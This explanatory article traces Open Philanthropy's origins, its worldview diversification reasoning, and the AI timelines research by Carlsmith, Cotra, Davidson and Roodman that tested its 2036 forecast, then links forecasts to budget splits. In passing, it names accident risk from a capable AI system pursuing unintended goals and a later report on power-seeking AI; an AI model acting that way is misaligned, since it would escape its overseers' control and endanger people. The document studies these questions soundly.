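# Why Open Philanthropy built in-house research on AI timelines and risk

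## Open Philanthropy and the beliefs behind its AI grants

Until November 2025, Open Philanthropy was the name of an American organisation that researches where large donors should give and recommends grants to them. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It began funding work on the dangers of advanced AI in 2015, when few other donors did. In 2019 it assigned several of its own researchers to test the beliefs behind its giving, which was unusual for a foundation. The most important was the belief that AI might transform the world within a couple of decades. It did this because of how it chose its causes and because much of its AI work depended on that one belief.

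### Origins and funders

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving in any field. Labs partnered with Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. In 2014 the partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project because they wanted a name that belonged to neither of them and because the work was turning into "something extremely different" from GiveWell's (Open Philanthropy, 2014).

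GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated legally on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that Open Philanthropy's "significantly more debatable work" might damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and fairly uncontroversial. The new company employed the staff who investigated and recommended grants. The money came mostly from Good Ventures, whose funders kept the final decision on how to divide it. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to reflect its work with a wider set of donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

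Open Philanthropy tried to choose its causes analytically, whereas most donors start with a cause they already care about and get analytical only afterwards. It used three criteria. *Importance* is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. *Neglectedness* is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since a dollar should do more good where others are not giving. *Tractability* is how much progress extra money could produce. The organisation also practised "hits-based giving", accepting that most of its grants might fail as long as a few very large successes made up for them.

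### Worldviews

A funder who counts the individuals a problem affects has to decide whether to include chickens and people who do not exist yet. Open Philanthropy worked through the chicken case in a 2016 essay on what it called worldview diversification. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, could save a year of life for about $100. Campaigns to make companies stop caging hens could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cent each.

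Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's should therefore rate the hen campaigns 10,000 times better than the bed nets. Someone who values the person's year 100 times more should still rate the campaigns 100 times better, and someone who thinks hens do not suffer in any way that matters should give them no value. The two causes come out about equal only for someone who values the person's year about 10,000 times more than the hen's.

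A *worldview*, in the essay's sense, is a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favours one kind of giving over another. It usually combines factual beliefs, moral beliefs and views on method, such as how far to trust a calculation based mostly on guesses.

The simple response is to pick the worldview that looks best and spend all the money on it. The essay gives two arguments for this option. A philanthropist does not go bankrupt when grants fail, so there is no obvious reason to diversify for safety as an investor would. And if one worldview would make giving 10,000 times more effective, even a 1% chance that it is right seems enough to justify choosing it.

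Open Philanthropy chose instead to put significant money behind each worldview it found highly plausible. The case for this depends on real uncertainty about which worldview is best, and on returns falling steeply as more money goes to any one of them. For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, Karnofsky's rough guess was that ten times the money would do only twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and let *X* be the good that one share of money does under one of the other nine. Giving one share to each worldview yields 5*X* + 9*X* = 14*X*. Giving all ten shares to the best one yields 2 × 5*X* = 10*X*, so spreading the money does 1.4 times as much good.

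That result depends heavily on the factor of five. On the same assumptions, the advantage disappears once the favourite is nine times as good as the rest, and beyond that concentration is better. Open Philanthropy conceded that the argument holds only between worldviews of roughly similar expected value, and that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. It replied that, all things considered, the plausible worldviews seemed to be "in the same ballpark". This is more a judgment than an argument, and people who think the far future matters overwhelmingly do not share it.

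Two of the other reasons in the essay do not depend on the ballpark claim. The first is a thought experiment about fairness, in which people with different values must agree on how to use money before any of them knows who will be rich. They might well agree that whoever ends up with a fortune should fund everyone's best causes up to the point of diminishing returns. Under the ten-for-two assumption, the rich person loses only half of what they would have achieved by funding only their own causes, while the others gain a great deal. The second, practical reason is that a funder with experienced staff in many fields can move quickly if it later changes its mind. Open Philanthropy did not think that ordinary donors, such as someone giving $100,000 a year, should diversify in this way.

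By January 2018, when it published an update on how it chose between causes, Open Philanthropy had settled on the worldviews that mattered most to it. A *longtermist* funder (then spelled "long-termist") judges a grant by how much it improves the odds that civilisation goes well in the long run. A *near-termist* funder considers the effects on people and animals living now or soon. One suggested near-termist test was to count only good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. Open Philanthropy divided the near-termist view further by whether animals count. Work on AI risk was mainly longtermist, though Open Philanthropy noted that a large enough reduction in the risk of catastrophe could be worth funding for the sake of people already alive.

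Research can only partly settle some of these disagreements. Open Philanthropy had by then published a long report on which creatures deserve moral concern, and its author was still unwilling to publish even rough guesses at how much a chicken matters compared with a person. When powerful AI might arrive is at least a question of fact, so research may help more there.

### The 2036 claim

Karnofsky took up that question in May 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version set out three ways to qualify:

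- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some technology that then drives a change of that size.
- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a change itself.

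The definition deliberately leaves open what kind of AI qualifies. A system that was excellent at scientific research and very poor at everything else could count, although it would not be "artificial general intelligence" in the usual sense of a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. This matters for the forecast because a definition that more kinds of AI can meet is easier to meet.

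Karnofsky then put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, and a figure of at least 1% highly robust. He meant that he was fairly confident that a "maximally thorough investigation", which nobody had done, would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more.

It had three supports, of very unequal strength.

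The first was expert opinion. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) found one survey that avoided the worst flaws in how the others chose respondents. In it, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. The mean dates were 2034 and 2072, and the standard deviation on the 50% date was 110 years. Karnofsky thought that most respondents had answered off the cuff. He also suspected errors in both directions, since people who work on AI might be too optimistic about it, while people who extrapolate from its past might miss how fast funding and the number of researchers were growing.

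The second piece of evidence, trends in computer hardware, was weak. Several forecasters had tried to estimate when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become affordable. Muehlhauser gave these forecasts very little weight, because estimates of how much computation a brain does differ by many orders of magnitude and because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. The forecasts also could not confirm the expert surveys, since the experts had probably read the forecasts. Muehlhauser concluded that we know "very little" about AI timelines, and his 70% confidence interval for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years away.

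Karnofsky relied most on the third support, long conversations with three machine-learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends, early in their careers and not a representative sample. They discussed whether human-level AI would need a very large number of specialised insights or only a few general ones. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either answer, but that recent events favoured the second. Deep learning, a single fairly simple method for fitting models to data, had driven rapid progress in one field after another. In the main image-recognition contest, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Karnofsky saw a "live possibility" that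 between one and three more advances as general as deep learning would be enough.

To probe this, the three advisers and three other early-career researchers listed core open problems, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do but no one had yet reproduced in a machine. The list did not look especially long, and no problem on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the six researchers' estimates implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

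That is the same number as Karnofsky's. The surveys and the hardware trends were consistent with it, but he wrote that they would not have justified it alone. He said he would have gone lower if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers' estimates had been gloomier. He also rejected the idea that a probability must be high merely because nobody can show it to be low. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% chance or less of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. He had reasons for the figure, but its main input was the judgment of half a dozen people, which an outsider could not inspect. Karnofsky had not published the list of open problems, and left it to the researchers whether to do so. He acknowledged that his view drew on "a large number of undocumented conversations", and that the only way he could think of for readers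 to reach it themselves was to become experts or to build their own close relationships with experts.

### Making AI a priority

The forecast was immediately useful because Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority for 2016. Karnofsky argued for that priority in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the usual three criteria.

On importance, he singled out two dangers that might cause a global catastrophe. One was misuse, in which a government, a terrorist group or someone else seeking power gets hold of an enormously powerful technology. The other was accident, in which a highly capable system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. On neglectedness, he knew of no similarly large private funder focused on these risks except Elon Musk, who was by then putting his effort into OpenAI.

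Karnofsky's main doubt had long been tractability. He had given significant weight to the argument that AI in the distant future would be so unlike today's that present safety research would be useless. That argument is much weaker if that future may be less than 20 years off. The 2036 claim therefore supported two of the three criteria. Without it, Karnofsky said, AI would probably remain one of the organisation's causes, but with a lower priority. At that stage, giving a cause high priority meant committing senior staff time more than money, because few grants were ready to make.

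Karnofsky listed the objections himself, including the risk of an "echo chamber" formed by his advisers and by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. As a partial check, the staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside their circle and talked with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few well-known researchers they suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not spent much time on the subject.

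Karnofsky had been a sceptic too. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recounted that he came across the idea of AI risk in 2007 and guessed that the relevant experts had good reasons not to worry. He later concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. His change of mind was, by his account, a major factor in the organisation's decision to work on AI.

### The end of 2018

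Two and a half years later, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that Open Philanthropy had recommended "well over $100 million" in grants for the year across six programmes: AI risk, pandemic preparedness, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, scientific research and effective altruism. About $70 million more went to charities that GiveWell had recommended or was helping to develop. He gave no separate total for AI, but the largest AI grant was a five-year one to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

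Open Philanthropy expected to give far more eventually, but preferred to hold money in reserve until it was surer of its priorities, including how much should go to longtermist work such as AI. Karnofsky described debatable views that still needed examining and writing up so that outsiders could criticise them, and gave the "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI by 2036 as an example.

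## The 2019 assignment and how it narrowed to AI timelines

In the same review, Karnofsky announced a new research function to examine those views, tentatively named "worldview investigations". It was to be a major priority for the research analysts Open Philanthropy had just hired, and Nick Beckstead led it at first. The researchers were to identify debatable views that were key to how the organisation chose its causes, examine the arguments for and against each one, and produce something that outsiders could read and criticise.

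Karnofsky had not decided what that something would be, but his best guess was reports with strong "reasoning transparency", meaning that readers can see what a conclusion rests on and how confident the author is. He also mentioned recorded conversations and reports by contractors or grantees. For the first year, he hoped only to have fairly thorough write-ups of one or two key beliefs by 2020, and they did not have to be ready for publication.

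He expected the work to be useful "whether or not the views withstand such scrutiny". If a belief failed, Open Philanthropy would change its mind while it still held much of its money in reserve. A written case for a belief that held up might persuade people who disagreed with it. The 2016 argument for the 10% figure could hardly do that, because it rested on conversations nobody else could inspect.

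But winning people over helps only if the belief is true, and a long report by people who already lean towards a conclusion can make a mistaken belief more convincing. The main protection against this was the plan to publish the arguments in a form critics could attack.

Open Philanthropy had one precedent for this kind of report, Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 *Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, which studied which creatures deserve moral concern. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Muehlhauser (2022) put its length at about 485 pages and said that it helped the organisation decide to extend its animal welfare grants to fish.

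### From several questions to one

A year later, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the researchers had started on several questions about AI risk. As they realised how long each would take, they came to focus exclusively on whether there is a strong case that transformative AI is reasonably likely within the next couple of decades.

Karnofsky did not list the questions they dropped or say why they kept this one. They most likely kept it because more depended on it. He had used it as his example when he announced the work, and in 2016 it had supported much of the argument for making AI a priority. It also affects the other questions, since there is less reason to study a technology's dangers now if the technology is a century away.

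The team only had to find out whether the probability of transformative AI was high enough to act on, not the year it would arrive. Karnofsky's 2016 claim of at least a 10% probability by 2036 offered a natural threshold. Two people whose best guesses were 2045 and 2060 could both accept that claim. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, two of the researchers, gave probabilities for 2036 specifically so that readers could compare them with Karnofsky's.

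The researchers divided the problem into parts. Joseph Carlsmith studied how much computing power would be enough to match a human brain. Cotra used his work to estimate when someone could afford to train an AI system that powerful. Davidson looked at how often ambitious research efforts succeed, leaving aside the details of AI. David Roodman studied the growth of the world economy over 12,000 years. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed all four reports as published.

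### How powerful is a brain?

The brain is the only known system that can do everything a person can do, so it offers some evidence about how powerful a computer would need to be to do the same. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, measured that power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating it.

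Carlsmith put most weight on a count of the signals that pass between brain cells, which he laid out in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, which connect at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. He thought each neuron probably fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Other processes in the brain matter too, but he guessed that most are too slow, imprecise or rare to raise the total much.

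The other methods served mainly as checks. One scales up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate. An old estimate for the retina, based on the assumption that the retina only detects edges and motion, implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain. Newer models of the retina imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Because these results are so far apart, Carlsmith gave this method less weight. He also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, since erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. He discussed the fourth method, which uses the amount of information the brain moves around, only briefly and did not vet it.

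Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. At the time, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 and could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Ten of them, for about $100,000, would reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if memory and communication between the chips were no obstacle.

Carlsmith compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. The estimate also did not imply that human-level AI was near, because the right software might be very hard to create. Carlsmith, whose training was in philosophy, also warned that the experts he spoke to might lean towards low numbers.

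Carlsmith's report therefore doesn't forecast a date. It did improve on the hardware forecasts, which were one of the weakest parts of the 2016 case. Estimates of the brain's computation still differed by many orders of magnitude, but readers could now see why, and which ones he found more believable.

### When could someone afford to train it?

Cotra's method treats much of the problem of creating the right software as a question of what computation costs. Machine learning developers create most of a system's abilities by training a model, which means running it on data a great many times and adjusting it as they go. In effect, they use computation to produce software they would not know how to write by hand. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model.

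Cotra shared the result, *Draft report on AI timelines*, on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She then forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how much more the largest developers would be willing to spend. The model becomes feasible in the first year when training it costs no more than those developers would spend.

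The hardest number to estimate is the amount of computation at the start. Cotra estimated it using several comparisons with biology, called "biological anchors". One of the lowest estimates is the computation a single brain performs as a person grows up. The highest is the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. The estimates between them are for an artificial neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain.

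At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so a young adult's lifetime of computation would have cost about $10 million. AI companies could already afford that, but none had a system that could do what a young adult can, so the simplest version of the lifetime anchor is probably too low. Cotra also expected the computation a dollar buys to double about every two and a half years, which would make the same training more than 80 times cheaper by 2036.

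The neural-network anchors depend heavily on how long a model has to work before it gets useful feedback. A language model predicts the next word and can learn from the result almost at once. A model that has to practise mastering new skills might work for hours on each attempt, and training it would take correspondingly more computation. Cotra's median estimate was several hours of the model's own time, which pushed her forecast later. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reports in its guide *Grokking Bioanchors* that she spread 90% of her weight over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

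In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that her report's headline result was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Those numbers were also close to her overall view when she finished the report.

The result depends on a large assumption about deep learning. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the techniques of 2020 would produce a transformative model if developers scaled them up to a large but not astronomical amount of computation. Someone who thought those techniques lacked something essential would have chosen a much lower probability and forecast a later date.

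Cotra's colleagues also had doubts. Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his review, *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was later added to a folder of public reviews. He mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach, which gives some weight to each of several rival anchors. Cotra herself warned that there might "well be some errors in the report".

Karnofsky still thought the biological anchors forecast was the most informative one he had for transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers, he acknowledged that its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable. He later argued, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that its value lay in limiting the range of reasonable views. That suited the team's question, because the team needed a rough probability much more than a date.

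### What does history suggest?

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) deliberately ignored most of the evidence Cotra used. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much work has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

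Davidson started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year.

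He replaced the 50% with a more sensible starting point. To choose one, he considered other ambitious but feasible technologies that serious research fields have tried to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. This led him to a first-year chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 300, his preferred version of the rule puts the chance of success after *n* failed years at

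1 / (300 + *n*).

If someone started with a 1 in 300 chance of AGI per year, 64 years of failure would lower it only to 1 in 364, for a total chance of about 4% by 2036. The failures hardly change the estimate because that person would have expected a long wait anyway. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. In his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

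Effort can be measured in researchers' work or computation as well as in calendar years. The number of AI researchers and the amount of computation they use have both grown quickly, so counting either one puts more "trials" in the years before 2036. With similar central assumptions, Davidson got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation. He gave each of the three measures 30% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave figures from 1% to 18% for 2036.

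He acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition. Readers could enter their own inputs in an online tool, and he published reviews by three academics along with his replies. This came close to what the original assignment called for.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) addresses a different reason for doubting the 2036 claim. Rich economies have grown at about 2% a year for over a century, so a change as large as the industrial revolution within 20 years can seem too strange to take seriously. Roodman looked at estimates of the world's total output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found that growth had sped up as the economy got bigger. A simple explanation is that larger economies produce more new ideas, which make the economy larger still.

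He built a model of this process with random shocks to allow for events such as the Black Death. The model fit the long record well, but when he ran it forward from 2019, output became infinite. The median year for this "explosion" was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite. A similar exercise in 1960 had predicted an infinite world population on 13 November 2026, and population growth began to slow within a decade. His own model underestimates economic growth in the 19th century and overestimates it since 1990. In the accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he noted that the infinities disappear if the model includes the depletion of natural resources, and that an explosion can then lead to a collapse.

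Roodman drew a looser conclusion, that the long-run record points to instability more than to steady growth. This weakens the argument that the next few decades must resemble the last few, but it isn't direct evidence about AI, and Roodman gave no probability for 2036. It is also less persuasive to anyone who distrusts rough estimates of economic output for dates like 5000 BCE.

### How well did the 10% claim hold up?

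Cotra's 15% is above Karnofsky's 10% threshold, and Davidson's 8% is slightly below it. The gap is smaller than it looks, because AGI as Davidson defines it is harder to achieve than transformative AI. He also left out direct evidence about how close AI researchers were to their goal, so someone who starts from his 8% and finds the recent progress of deep learning impressive could easily end up above 10%. Karnofsky's safer claim, that the chance was at least 1%, holds even on Davidson's low-end estimate of 1%.

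Having both forecasts helps because they could go wrong for different reasons. Cotra's fails if the brain is a poor guide to how much computing power is needed to train AI, while Davidson's fails if AI is unlike the technologies he compared it with. Suppose each method has a 30% chance of supporting a false claim. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both support it is only 9%. If they share the same mistaken assumption, the chance can be as high as 30%, in which case the second method adds no evidence.

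The Open Philanthropy reports were only partly independent. Cotra relied on Carlsmith's estimates, so their two reports make up one line of evidence. Davidson's measure based on computation used some of Cotra's anchors and her tentative forecasts of spending and prices. His other two measures, which did not depend on her work, gave 4% and 8%, both under the threshold.

The authors also commented on one another's drafts, and Beckstead guided Carlsmith and Davidson. Carlsmith's project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, one of the three friends whose views had shaped Karnofsky's original figure. Carlsmith noted that the project later broadened considerably and that its conclusions were his own. Even so, the research was not an independent test of the original claim.

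The biggest improvement on 2016 was that outsiders could now see the reasoning. A critic could reject the 80% chance that deep learning would scale, or change the 1-in-300 starting point, and work out what followed. But few people would have had time to check everything. Muehlhauser put the series at about 1,185 pages (some 355,000 words at 300 per page), including Davidson's separate report on explosive economic growth but excluding blog posts and supplementary material.

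Muehlhauser thought the length was justified. In his experience, single papers under 100 pages rarely do much to settle large strategic questions, because they cannot be thorough enough to persuade people or support later work. A reader objected that a series of shorter papers would draw criticism earlier, before the author had committed to one long argument. This objection has some force for research meant to invite criticism. Muehlhauser agreed that a series could work, but said it almost never did unless the same person or team wrote all of it.

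Open Philanthropy did not adopt the reports as its official position. In a 2024 guide to its staff's writing on AI, it stated that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its programme staff often disagreed. By the review of 2020, the worldview investigations team had moved on to studying what risks transformative AI might pose, the subject of Carlsmith's later report on power-seeking AI.

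The dates in these reports are forecasts from 2020 and 2021, and Cotra soon revised hers. In her two-year update in 2022, she raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, mainly because she had lowered her threshold. She now thought that AI able to do most machine-learning research would be enough, because it could speed up the development of everything else. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she said she expected AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer work "probably in the early 2030s". A retrospective on her report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), concluded that most of its disputed assumptions had held up, but that a date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

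## How much money AI should get

Open Philanthropy wanted a better forecast because it had a growing budget to divide. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview from January 2021, Cotra recalled that around the end of 2018 the organisation hoped to expand its giving greatly, since Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. It needed to decide which worldviews and causes should get most of the increase. AI timelines felt like the most urgent of the factual questions that could affect that decision.

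In his review of 2019, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy needed plans for three decisions:

- how to divide its capital between longtermist and near-termist giving
- how to choose among longtermist causes, such as AI risk and pandemics
- how to choose among near-termist causes, such as malaria and farm animal welfare

He called worldview investigations "crucial" for dividing the capital and for choosing among longtermist causes, "but not as much" for choosing among near-termist ones. By then the investigations were all about AI timelines, which say little about whether bed nets do more good than cleaner air in India. Evidence on how many lives each option improves per dollar is much more useful for that choice.

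Karnofsky concluded that this work needed a "fundamentally different kind of team". Alexander Berger, who had co-founded GiveWell Labs with him, led the team and hired two research fellows, Peter Favaloro and Zachary Robinson. They looked for near-termist giving that could beat GiveWell's top charities.

Cotra described Berger's near-termist side as trying to be the best economists they could be, and the longtermist side as trying to be the best philosophers. The near-termist researchers could compare hundreds of possible causes quantitatively. Some longtermist causes had only about ten people working on them anywhere, and no record of results to measure. A funder choosing among these causes has to rely much more on forecasts.

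### From a forecast to a budget

The date transformative AI arrives affects both how much today's grants can achieve and how large the danger is during the years a funder cares about. If transformative AI is a century away, later events may erase the effects of those grants, and another generation can take up the problem.

How much good the money does depends partly on the size of the risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose $1 billion spent on any catastrophic risk removes 0.1% of it. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the period, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, the risk from AI is 10% × 10% = 1%, and the money removes 0.001 percentage points of it. If another danger, such as an engineered pandemic, has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same money removes 0.0005 percentage points, so AI is twice as good a use of it.

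If the chance of transformative AI is only 1%, the ranking reverses. The billion dollars then reduces AI risk by 0.0001 points, a fifth of what it would achieve against the other danger. The two causes are equal when the chance is 5%, which lies between Karnofsky's two thresholds from 2016, 10% and 1%.

A large funder also has to allow for diminishing returns. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, explained that Open Philanthropy usually assumes logarithmic returns where it lacks clear data, so if a field has 1% less money, the next grant in it does about 1% more good. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already going to it. A funder does best by dividing its budget in proportion to the risks, because that makes this ratio the same for every cause.

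If no one else funds either cause, the invented example gives these results:

| Chance of transformative AI | Risk from AI | Risk removed by the first $1 billion (percentage points) | AI's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.0005 | 50% |
| 8% | 0.8% | 0.0008 | 62% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.001 | 67% |
| 15% | 1.5% | 0.0015 | 75% |

AI gets most of the money whether the forecast is Davidson's 8% or Cotra's 15%, but the difference between 1% and 10% matters a great deal. A rough forecast would therefore have been enough for much of this decision.

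Larger changes in the forecast could still matter. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra (2021) wrote that a median date of 2032 instead of 2050 "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". She added that staff were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines than those in her report. She also thought that timelines should affect which AI projects get funded, since some take much longer than others to produce results.

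But the timelines forecast is only one number in the calculation. If the chance that AI ends in catastrophe is 1% instead of 10%, or if $1 billion removes 0.01% of the risk instead of 0.1%, the case for funding AI work weakens as much as if the forecast fell tenfold. The reports on timelines did not narrow either estimate.

### The last dollar

If a funder makes its best grants first, its later ones do less good. The *last dollar* is the least valuable grant it expects to make before its money runs out. A dollar spent today can't be spent later, so a grant today has to do more good than the last dollar would. Cotra said that, in principle, a funder that knew the value of its last dollar should each year fund every grant that would do more good and keep the rest of its money.

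In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) had discussed the same problem as a question of where to set the bar for recommending a grant. Open Philanthropy first looked for one bar for all its giving. In its January 2018 update, it abandoned that approach and planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard.

The charity GiveDirectly set an obvious minimum standard for near-termist giving that helps people. It gives cash to people roughly 100 times poorer than the average American, so Cotra expected each dollar to do about 100 times as much good for them as for the average American. So many people are that poor that Open Philanthropy could have spent all its money this way without returns falling much.

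Cotra looked for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a single project that could absorb a huge sum and still do a reasonable amount of good. She chose biosecurity over AI because biological research is expensive and already employs many people whom a funder could pay to do useful work. The AI safety field was so small that it was unclear whether there would be enough to fund.

The project she had in mind would speed up the response to a new disease. At the time, developing a vaccine or antiviral drug and starting to distribute it took several months to a year. She thought heavy spending might cut this to a month or a few weeks. The money could pay for vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, tools to sequence a virus where it first appears, and faster ways to find drugs that bind to it.

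Her calculation assumed that the world would eventually develop these abilities and that the money would only make them arrive sooner. If they arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit would be avoiding some fraction of one year's risk that a pandemic destroys humanity's future.

The answer was about $200 trillion per world saved. This is a ratio. The project itself would cost billions and remove a very small part of the risk. At that price, $1 billion buys a reduction of 0.0005 percentage points, the same reduction as for the other danger in the invented example. Cotra compared $200 trillion to everyone in the world working on the problem for about 18 months, and considered it a good price for saving the world. She did not say in the interview what level of pandemic risk she had assumed, so listeners could not check the figure.

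She meant it as a conservative estimate. In practice Open Philanthropy would spread its longtermist money over several causes, and she thought AI risk was more cost-effective than biosecurity at the time. But she expected returns in AI to fall far enough that the last dollar spent there would do less good than it would in biosecurity, so she favoured funding both.

Cotra's estimate mattered for the split between longtermist and near-termist giving because Open Philanthropy was unsure that longtermists could use all the money. There is little reason to double a worldview's budget if doing so achieves nothing even by that worldview's own standards. The estimate suggested that longtermists could use the money. It did not change how much they spent at the time, because the main obstacle was a shortage of suitable people and organisations to fund.

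When the interview came out, Cotra was starting a similar estimate for AI. She planned to consider about ten projects that could each take a tenth of the money, and to make a best guess this time instead of a conservative one. She gave no figure for it in the interview.

### What a forecast could not settle

Even a perfect forecast would not show how much future generations should count. Preventing extinction saves the people alive at the time and allows an enormous number of others to exist. In the January 2018 update, Karnofsky wrote that his intuitions favoured helping people who will exist anyway over ensuring that more people exist. But he thought there was an "easily over 10%" chance that he would eventually decide that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than the number of lives saved today would imply.

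Cotra said that on the longtermist view the future might be 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. The difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of transformative AI is only one order of magnitude, so a longtermist will hardly ever prefer to spend on people living now, whatever the AI forecast. If transformative AI turned out to be far away, they would fund other work to benefit the future, or save the money.

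Open Philanthropy found that the obvious way to handle moral uncertainty, averaging across views weighted by their probability, can give different results depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a hen matters 1% as much as a person and that hens do not matter at all. Measured in human lives, a hen is then worth 0.5% of a person on average. Sparing hens is so cheap that this is enough for the hen campaigns to win easily.

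If the unit of value is a hen, a person is worth 100 units on one view and an astronomical number on the other. The average is also astronomical, so this calculation favors helping people. Both calculations use the same beliefs, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear principle for choosing between the units. It thought the same problem arose in comparing people alive today with future generations.

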